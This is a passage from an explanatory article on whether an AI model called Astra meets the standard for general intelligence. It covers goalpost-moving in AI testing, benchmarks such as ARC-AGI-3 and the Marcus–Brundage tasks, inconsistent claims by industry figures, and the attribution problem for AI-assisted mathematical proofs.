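Forrester also accuses the critics of moving the goalposts, a complaint with some historical basis. Musser describes how, after machines mastered chess, Go and conversation, the field redrew the boundary each time to keep people and machines apart. If every test stops counting once a machine passes it, no evidence could show that a machine has general intelligence.

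Giving up a test is reasonable, however, if the machine that passed it turns out to lack what the test was supposed to detect. Chess computers, for example, could do almost nothing except play chess. Rejecting a test *only* because a machine passed it would be unreasonable, and the best protection against that is to write down the standard beforehand.

Two of Astra's prominent critics do well by that measure. ARC Prize had said in advance that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and Marcus chose his ten tasks almost two years before Astra appeared. ARC Prize replaces its benchmarks as machines master them, but it says openly that it is measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI. Its tests are much better suited to showing that a gap remains than to certifying that it has closed.

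Some supporters have been less consistent. Huang accepted Fridman's criterion of a billion-dollar company in March, but by the summer he was telling investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. In September he said again that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Altman also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

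### What later models have changed

OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, Live Science reports. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Neither it nor Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. There are still no published results for either model on the Remote Labor Index, in a long adversarial Turing test or on all ten of the Marcus–Brundage tasks. Astra scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, so the benchmark can no longer measure much improvement in that setup.

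The evidence on discovery has grown much stronger since September, mainly because of the Riemann proof. But that proof has the same attribution problem as the Navier–Stokes proof. Anthropic used an internal version of Claude, which worked with a professional mathematician, so the result can't be credited to a model that outsiders can put through the other tests.
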